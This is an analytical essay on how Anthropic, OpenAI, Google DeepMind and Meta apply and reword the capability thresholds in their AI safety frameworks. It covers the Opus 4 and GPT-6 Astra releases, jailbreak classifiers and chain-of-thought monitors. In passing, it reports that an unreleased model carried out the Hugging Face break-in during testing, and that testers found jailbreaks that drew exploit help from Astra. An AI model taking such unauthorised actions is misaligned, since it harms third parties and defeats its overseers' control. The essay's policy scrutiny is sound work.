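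Under the April 2026 edition, Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level only after "the appropriate governance function" has reviewed the safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify who sits on this body. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without a full capability assessment if the same body accepts the risk.

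Google DeepMind's security rules are looser still. The company recommends a level of protection for each threshold, on a scale devised by RAND, but may accept less if it judges the security adequate on other grounds. For example, its protections might match those that other companies give to similar models, or the benefits of publishing the weights might outweigh the risks. Google DeepMind argues that strict security does society little good unless the whole industry adopts it. This is partly true, because a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could wait for the others to adopt strict security first.

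Meta begins by testing a model without safeguards. Its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk then assign the model a level, which determines what protections it needs. If the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, Meta will deploy or develop it only when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". Staff then assess the remaining risk, and either of the two executives can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The chief AI officer also supervises the whole evaluation process, so one person can oversee the tests, help set the level and approve the release.

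In an earlier version of its framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take further measures. The corresponding sentence in the current version drops the promise to stop and mentions only the measures. Development still depends on validated safeguards, so the practical difference may be small, but the old sentence was easier to hold Meta to. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework on 8 April, together with the safety report on the Muse Spark model, so outsiders could not examine the rules before Meta applied them.

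### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. The company released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under the lower ASL-2 standard.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a TIME report that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, so this possibility was enough for the threshold to apply.

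Nobody has since shown that Opus 4 was over the threshold. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, found no large uplift, but it ended after Anthropic had to decide. Anthropic may therefore have paid for protections that this model did not need, which will sometimes happen to any company that acts when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

The most visible change was a set of classifiers, AI systems trained to recognise a particular kind of content. Anthropic used some to block dangerous exchanges as they happened, and more powerful ones to search for jailbreaks afterwards. It exempted some users from these restrictions. It worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

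Anthropic also tightened its security by limiting outbound network traffic to make the complete weights harder to steal, according to Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so limiting how fast data can leave gives the company more time to notice a theft.

Anthropic had the protections ready for Opus 4 because it had started early. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the company's most recent model, did not need ASL-3, but that Anthropic began implementing the standard because upcoming models were increasingly likely to need it. Anthropic could therefore classify Opus 4 as potentially dangerous and release it at the same time. Much of the cost had already gone into hiring and engineering, and the rest would go into the computing power needed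 to run the filters.

The policy also required Anthropic to check that Opus 4 did not need more than ASL-3. Anthropic (2025) determined that the model did not cross the next threshold for AI research. The company still wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, and asked METR to review it, as practice for later models that would require one. The decision to release Opus 4 did not depend on the result, so Anthropic could learn with little risk how an outside review would work, but the exercise was a poor test of whether the company would accept an unwelcome review.

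### OpenAI's first High classifications

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon. According to METR's survey, two earlier products had approached the biological threshold. OpenAI had found that o1-preview could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, and that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

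In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and software to carry out tasks for its user. It was the first system the company treated as High in biology. An agent can act as well as advise, which raises a concern that a chatbot does not. OpenAI's biological tests already covered this, since they examine both what a system knows and whether it can work with tools, for instance to order ingredients online.

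OpenAI made the classification as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with the product. It still had to have High-standard security and safeguards against misuse in place before the launch.

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. A model is High in this area if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Paying customers want similar skills in a coding model, because they can use them to find and fix flaws in software.

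The extra rule for cybersecurity also mattered more for this model than it would for a chatbot, because a software company's own engineers are obvious users of a coding model. The duty to have safeguards against misalignment could therefore apply well before the first sale. OpenAI could meet it by showing that the model could not carry out a severe attack by itself, that it reliably followed instructions, or that people and monitoring software would stop it in time. It could also restrict the model's permissions. These arguments differ greatly in strength, and the framework lets OpenAI choose among them. The release later led to a legal complaint.

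OpenAI launched both products in the month it announced their classifications. Its framework commits it to publish its reasons for deploying and information about the safeguards on a High model, but not how long those safeguards delayed the launch. A delay of a few weeks could have gone unnoticed outside the company.

### Why the sales went ahead

In all three cases, the company still put the model on sale, but under tighter conditions. Meta did the same in July 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the company could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model met the high-risk threshold in both cybersecurity and the chemical and biological area. Meta added safeguards, judged that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower", and released the model. This resembles the method OpenAI abandoned in 2025, which based the decision on the level of risk after safeguards.

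The sales could go ahead partly because the companies saw the thresholds coming. Capability had risen over a series of models, so they could build protections while their current products were still below them. It also helped that many of the protections, such as filters and account checks, are separate from the model, so engineers can develop them before the model is finished.

Biology was also a convenient place to start because few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. A company can block such requests without losing much business, and can make exceptions for researchers who need them. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so a filter strict enough to stop criminals would also annoy security professionals. Vetting customers avoids some of this conflict, but it costs money and deters some of them.

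A less flattering explanation for the punctual releases is that the companies decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough. If "sufficiently minimized" had meant that no outside team could find a universal jailbreak in six months of trying, some of these products might have been released much later or not at all. Either good preparation or a low standard would have let a company release on time. To tell which it was, outsiders would need to know what standard each company had set before it saw the results, and whether its safeguards met that standard.

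## How thresholds are reworded as models approach them

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first thresholds in 2023, when their models were still well short of most of them. When a company later tests a new model against an old threshold, it can apply the wording as written, interpret it by deciding what a loose word such as "significantly" covers in this case, or amend it and judge the model by the new wording.

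The people who apply an AI developer's safety framework are usually the same few who revise it, whereas most countries give these powers to different institutions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would follow either officer's judgement wherever the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", and would try to clear up the ambiguity in the next edition. One officer's interpretation could therefore become the policy's wording. The board must approve amendments and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it doesn't need the trust's consent.

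Anthropic publishes every edition with a log of what changed, so outsiders can compare the wordings. But they may get no warning of a change, because the current edition allows Anthropic to publish it on the day it takes effect. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to publish changes beforehand.

### Learning, or moving the goalposts

The first thresholds were guesses about systems that did not yet exist, so some were bound to be wrong. Both companies call their frameworks living documents. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

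On the less charitable reading, a rule will never cost the company anything if the company can rewrite it whenever a model gets close. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, but concedes that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Five tests help to tell the two apart, although none is conclusive.

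- **Timing.** An amendment a few weeks before a release deserves more suspicion than one made years ahead. But people often notice that a definition is bad only when they try to use it, so honest corrections will also cluster around the models that force the question.
- **Direction.** If a company's early mistakes were as likely to be too lax as too strict, about half of its corrections should tighten the rules. Five loosening amendments in a row would then have about a 3% chance. This assumption fails if the company set its first thresholds low on purpose.
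- **Stated reason.** A good reason is specific enough to be wrong, and would apply equally to a rival's model.
- **Who approved it.** Approval means more when it comes from someone who doesn't gain from the release.
- **The old text.** If the old and new wordings give the same answer for the model in question, the amendment hasn't yet changed anything.

The old-text test is the most informative but the hardest for outsiders to run, because the company holds most of the evidence. The approval test does little to distinguish Anthropic's amendments, since they all go through the same people under its policy. In April 2026 the company let the trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but did not give it a veto over threshold wording.

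### Anthropic's amendments before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy treated "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more testing, and Anthropic would prepare safeguards faster, but the higher standard would no longer apply automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threat was, and it now believed these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3.

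Anthropic seems to have made this change mostly because it had learned more. It admitted that the old trigger was provisional, and in the same edition it added a new threshold for AI research. The old trigger could also have mattered for only another seven months, because Opus 4 then got ASL-3 protections over biological risks. However, the checkpoint that replaced the trigger was a weak commitment. By May 2025, it covered a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic promised only to "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

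The October edition also let six months' worth of improvements to a model accumulate before a full reassessment, up from three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing better. This is plausible, but the change also reduced the company's workload.

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The commitment was meant to ensure that the company would know how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it had an ASL-3 one. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat groups, and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

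Less than eight weeks later, Opus 4 became the first ASL-3 model. Anthropic might have kept the old promise had it remained in place, because the March edition did describe more advanced thresholds for weapons and AI research. But the promise was meant to stop models from getting ahead of the rules. Later events count against the amendment on this point, because Anthropic gave up numbered levels for future models in February 2026 without ever having specified ASL-4 protections in its policy.

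Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop an insider such as a skilled engineer who decided to steal the weights.

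Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway, so they added little to the total risk. The weak point in this argument is that a thief could publish the weights, giving large numbers of people the model without safeguards.

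Of the early amendments, this one most plausibly changed an outcome. If Anthropic's security could not stop sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the old text would have required the company to adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance or withdraw the model. Anthropic did not publish an assessment of Opus 4 against the old wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the release depended on the new wording.

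Across these editions, Anthropic added thresholds for capabilities its models were not yet expected to have and relaxed requirements its next models might soon have to meet. Counting the amendments that tightened the policy against those that loosened it would make the record look more balanced than it was.

### Twice as fast

Anthropic has reworded its AI R&D threshold more often than any other. The October 2024 version covered systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

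Anthropic measured acceleration in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It estimated that each year from 2018 to early 2024, developers used 4.2 times as much computing power, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A scale-up of that size in one year would meet the higher threshold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and with a factor of 2 the threshold would have been about 550.

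Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. This looks suspicious, because a model will presumably be able to do a junior researcher's job before it can double the pace of the field, but the practical effect may have been small. The dropped threshold had required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already put in place, and an argument that the company had dealt with the risk from misaligned models. Version 3.0 moved that argument to a separate category for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage.

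The higher threshold survived, but Anthropic changed its wording in February, April and July 2026.

| Edition | What would meet the threshold | Baseline for progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), higher threshold | One year's growth in effective compute equals two years' worth | Average for 2018 to early 2024, about 35 times a year |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
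| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and could speed up further | Rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, except that further acceleration must seem likely | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI |

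The doubling is easy to misread because AI progress compounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a total gain of 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An 18-fold gain, which is only twice the usual 9, would fall far short of that.

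This also differs from making researchers twice as productive. If experiments have to wait for computing power, staff who write code twice as fast will not produce results twice as fast. The policy says more generally that doubling research inputs need not double the rate of progress.

The example implies that a company achieving a scale-up of S in a year, against a baseline of B, is progressing log S ÷ log B times as fast as the baseline. With S = 81 and B = 9, the result is exactly 2. If the company decides that it would have managed a 12-fold scale-up without AI's help, the same 81-fold year gives 1.77, and the threshold is not met. Since April 2026 the baseline has been a rate that nobody can observe, so a moderate disagreement about it can determine whether the threshold is met.

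There was still a good reason for the change. Version 2.2's numerical definition applied whatever the cause of the faster progress, so a burst of hiring or a huge new data centre could have met it. Under version 3.1, the test is whether it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which is closer to what the threshold is meant to detect.

The July amendment addressed a different problem, which was what rate of progress a doubling should be measured against. Suppose AI companies once achieved a 9-fold scale-up every year without AI tools. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so the companies would now achieve only 3-fold without the tools, but with them they still achieve 9-fold. Under version 3.1, this is a doubling, because progress is compared with what it would be without AI, and 9-fold is two 3-fold scale-ups (3 × 3). Under version 3.4,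 the same year falls well short, because it only equals the fastest earlier rate, and a doubling would require an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and that progress at a steady pace doesn't count. The argument is coherent and would apply to any company. But the amendment makes the threshold harder to meet, and its timing was awkward.

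### A threshold met without a model

That timing became clear in November. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) followed Anthropic's findings through the company's reports and the prospectus it had filed with the US securities regulator. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the policy's illustrative baseline, that would be a scale-up of about 76 times, compared with the 81 needed.

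METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after the amendment took effect, but reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. An amendment that adds a condition can easily decide a case this close, but whether this one did depends on baselines that Anthropic has not made public.

Anthropic then changed its finding, saying in an amended prospectus of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, added that the company was considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models.

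On 10 November a second amendment stated that Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

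As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. The policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling, and the card is about one model while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Allowing expectations is sensible because benchmarks improve only after the research that produced the better models is finished, so a company that waited for clear results would always decide late.

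The determination is evidence against the simplest version of the goalposts theory. Anthropic had spent months narrowing this threshold, then declared it met based on a forecast, when it could probably have waited for clearer data. But it made the declaration in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects from them.

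The measures Anthropic must take after a model crosses a threshold have also become less definite. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the higher threshold needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. Under version 3.4, the company plans ambitious security research, full logging of important development work, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but it won't commit to following such recommendations alone.

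Even the requirement for outside review depends on interpretation. Anthropic must commission a review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI R&D threshold. Read literally, this requirement does not apply if the threshold is treated as met on the basis of expectation and no model has been designated as crossing it. Anthropic could read the requirement more broadly, and said in November that it was still "evaluating the implications".

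### Novel weapons and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns skilled attackers, while its ordinary biological threshold concerns novices. In version 2.2, the novel-weapons threshold covered a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by bringing a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class weapons programme.

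From February 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. On 26 May, Anthropic changed the test to whether a model can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. To cross the threshold now, a model must enable a team with millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of top PhD programmes to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

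The new threshold requires more help from the model but a lower level of harm. If a team gets a great deal of help from a model but still needs the specialist, the model could cross the old threshold but not the new one. The new text covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, so a model that replaced the specialist for a weapon at the low end of that range would cross only the new threshold.

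Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, even though it wrote in the card that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That phrase is very close to the old wording and doesn't mention replacing anyone.

The verdict might well have been different under the old text, but Anthropic would also have had to find that the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19 and to moderately resourced teams, the old text's example. It could have reached the same verdict without an amendment by deciding that the weapons in question were not "far beyond" anything in the past. An amendment is at least recorded in the changelog, whereas a narrow interpretation of "far beyond" might have appeared only as a line in a system card, or not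 at all.

The only reason given in the changelog is that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". This has some merit, since "significantly help" is hard to test, for the same reasons it is hard to test with novices, and scarce expertise is a more definite thing to look for. But Anthropic must have known a good deal about Mythos 5 by late May, and it did not say how the model would have fared under the sentence it had just removed, though one more paragraph in the system card would have settled the question.

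Anthropic had only a modest amount to gain, however. Crossing the threshold would have committed it to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early. Wider filters would probably have annoyed some legitimate biologists and chemists, but the plan did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

### OpenAI's dropped category and promised rewrite

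OpenAI's largest deletion came in April 2025, when the second edition of its framework dropped persuasion, one of the four risk categories in the 2023 version. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Dropping the category goes further than rewording it, because it leaves no persuasion threshold for a model to cross.

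OpenAI could defend the decision on the grounds that its framework now covers only severe harm, measured in deaths, injuries and economic damage, and propaganda rarely causes harm that can be counted that way. Anthropic had never included persuasion, and wrote in 2025 that it did not understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind, however, still has thresholds for harmful manipulation, so the difficulty of measuring it did not lead every company to leave it out.

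The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new edition came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on the framework as head of preparedness, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The timing suggests but does not show that OpenAI revised the framework because it wanted to move faster.

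The next rewrite seems to be heading the other way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. It cited the Hugging Face break-in, which an unreleased model had carried out during testing, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI also wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

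Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the old text, although it had already announced that the framework needed replacing and could have delayed the classification until the new edition was ready. This is the best result in either company's history on the old-text test, because OpenAI decided the classification by the old wording.

By the start of December OpenAI had apparently still not published a third edition of its framework, and many of its newest requirements appeared only in company posts. In its November post, OpenAI says decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, although the framework makes the group's recommendations a fixed step. The new requirements may be stricter in substance than the old ones, but a company can change a practice described in a post without recording an amendment.

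### From lists of controls to safety cases

Both companies have also changed what they require of themselves once a model is dangerous. Anthropic's early policies attached a list of controls to each safety level. In October 2024 it replaced many of the specific measures for ASL-3 with outcomes it had to achieve. In February 2026 it gave up lists for future models because it had found them "overly rigid". A developer should now make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause catastrophic harm, and Anthropic suggests what that argument would probably need to cover.

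OpenAI moved from a score after safeguards in 2023 to a Safeguards Report in 2025, and then to the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a full safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had already introduced.

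A list of required safeguards goes out of date, and a company can complete every item on it and still be unsafe. A safety argument has to address the particular model and threat, and it can also set a higher standard. For AI systems that automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe, whereas ASL-3 security did not cover sophisticated insiders at all.

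Someone has to decide whether the argument in a safety case is strong. When Anthropic removed insiders from the threats covered by its security standard in 2025, anyone could compare the two editions and see the change. If the standard instead requires a strong argument, a company's executives can accept a weaker one the next year without changing the text. Safety cases therefore make amendment less necessary and interpretation more important, and interpretation is much harder for outsiders to see. If future changelogs show fewer loosened thresholds, that might only mean the thresholds have become too general to need loosening.

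Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says the best solution is probably to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has also moved towards common standards. Its leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would centre on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

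OpenAI would base the levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. A company can't reinterpret a number as easily as the word "significantly". But the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and it would let them change as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published for its own models come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

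## GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "without human intervention" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way to break into software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about. The second is that the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

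OpenAI published this text in April 2025. About sixteen months later, it had to decide whether the text described GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model it wanted to sell to the public.

### The 2023 and 2025 rules

OpenAI lists no rewording of the cyber conditions in its log of the main changes between the December 2023 and April 2025 editions. The consequences of a Critical rating changed more. Under the 2023 rules, a second score, measured with safeguards in place, would have decided whether OpenAI could keep developing Astra and release it. Under the 2025 rules, safeguards do not change a Critical rating, and release depends on OpenAI's own judgement of those safeguards.

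Astra might have passed the older test too. With its ordinary safeguards on, it completed only 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, and previously reported jailbreaks produced no working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. But OpenAI's testers found new jailbreaks that did get the model to help with exploits. Under the 2023 rules, the company would have had to fix these and then defend a score on a scale it had published in advance.

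The 2025 text also sets the threshold below the danger it describes. The danger is a model that can find and use exploits "for all software", while the threshold requires only "many" systems. A lower threshold makes sense because it gives the company some warning, but "many" could mean five systems or five hundred.

### Applying the words to Astra

OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary in *Path to Astra* is a softer version of the first: with the right tools and access, Astra can exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026.

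The most direct evidence on whether Astra can attack "many" systems, as the threshold requires, comes from long tests in which OpenAI's security experts had it attack real, widely used software. OpenAI described the results for two targets, a web browser and an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of the computer). Astra found previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in both and turned them into working attacks. Two systems are too few to count as "many", so evidence of breadth has to come from other tests. Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

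It is also debatable whether browsers and operating systems count as "critical systems". They are critical in the sense that nearly everyone depends on them. But OpenAI's catastrophe scenarios also include attacks on industrial control systems and international finance, and its published results do not mention tests on either.

The evidence conflicts on whether Astra can break into hardened systems, which have added defences that make their flaws difficult to exploit. Astra got through a hardened configuration of the operating system within 12 hours. In the browser test it succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. However, Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular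 observed "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets".

OpenAI published both results without reconciling them. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened", or Astra may have had more help in OpenAI's tests, where it could search the web and direct up to 64 subagents. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet.

The evidence for "without human intervention" is better. OpenAI allowed its experts to supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not to offer ideas or steer the research. People still chose the target, supplied its source code and set up the tools. In the browser test, they also told Astra halfway through that the target was the wrong version. A very strict reading would count this as human intervention, but the experts did not tell Astra how to attack the target, and the threshold seems meant to cover a model that no longer needs human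 expertise.

Astra's benchmark scores add less evidence than they seem to. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from training. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

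OpenAI published indicative thresholds for its main biology tests but none for the cyber tests, so the classification rested on judgement. OpenAI could easily have defended the opposite judgement by citing Irregular's result and concluding that Astra fell just short on "hardened". Instead, it chose the classification that put more restrictions on its product. But the Hugging Face break-in in July had already pushed it to build many of the controls a Critical model would need, so the classification was less of a burden than it would have been a few months earlier.

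### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, gave the first public notice that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It introduced stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that Astra did not yet have a Critical classification.

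OpenAI also delayed the release. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered this information to the administration. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slow the release of one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

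On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

The threshold was only one of the reasons for these measures. OpenAI's August post says the company slowed down because of both the test results and the Hugging Face break-in. Astra took no part in the break-in, but OpenAI was still dealing with the aftermath when the results came in. *Path to Astra* says the two-week pause followed the incident and was used to harden OpenAI's training infrastructure. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) also links the new security rules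 to the hack. The table sorts the main measures by the cause that best fits OpenAI's account.

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Pause on running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face incident |
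| Large training run for future versions of Astra held until 28 August | Both; OpenAI did not separate them |
| Monitoring extended to all other use of Astra with tools | "Cannot rule out" finding |
| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | "Cannot rule out" finding |
| Delayed release, and limits on advanced cyber functions | "Cannot rule out" finding, then the Critical classification |

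The monitoring in the third row can't be a result of the Critical threshold, because it also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. The last three rows are fairly strong evidence that the threshold had an effect of its own. OpenAI dates the extra monitoring of Astra to its finding of 7 August, and it cited the threshold as the reason for the pause on non-compliant work on the day it announced the pause.

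On 22 September, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, and rated it High. OpenAI had already learned the lessons of the incident by then, but it gave GPT-6 Sol the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol, not the fuller set it had built for Astra. If fear of another incident had been the only reason for Astra's safeguards, the two models' safeguards should have been more alike. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6 Sol is less capable, and OpenAI might have protected it less even without a written threshold.

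eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* was right that none of this amounted to a freeze. Product work and most research continued, and OpenAI stopped only a narrow set of high-risk training and testing.

### Safeguards and access

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to guard against people using the model for attacks and against the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers that can interrupt an answer while a second system checks it. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests. To limit unauthorised actions, a separate monitor reviews Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and actions, and can pause or end the task.

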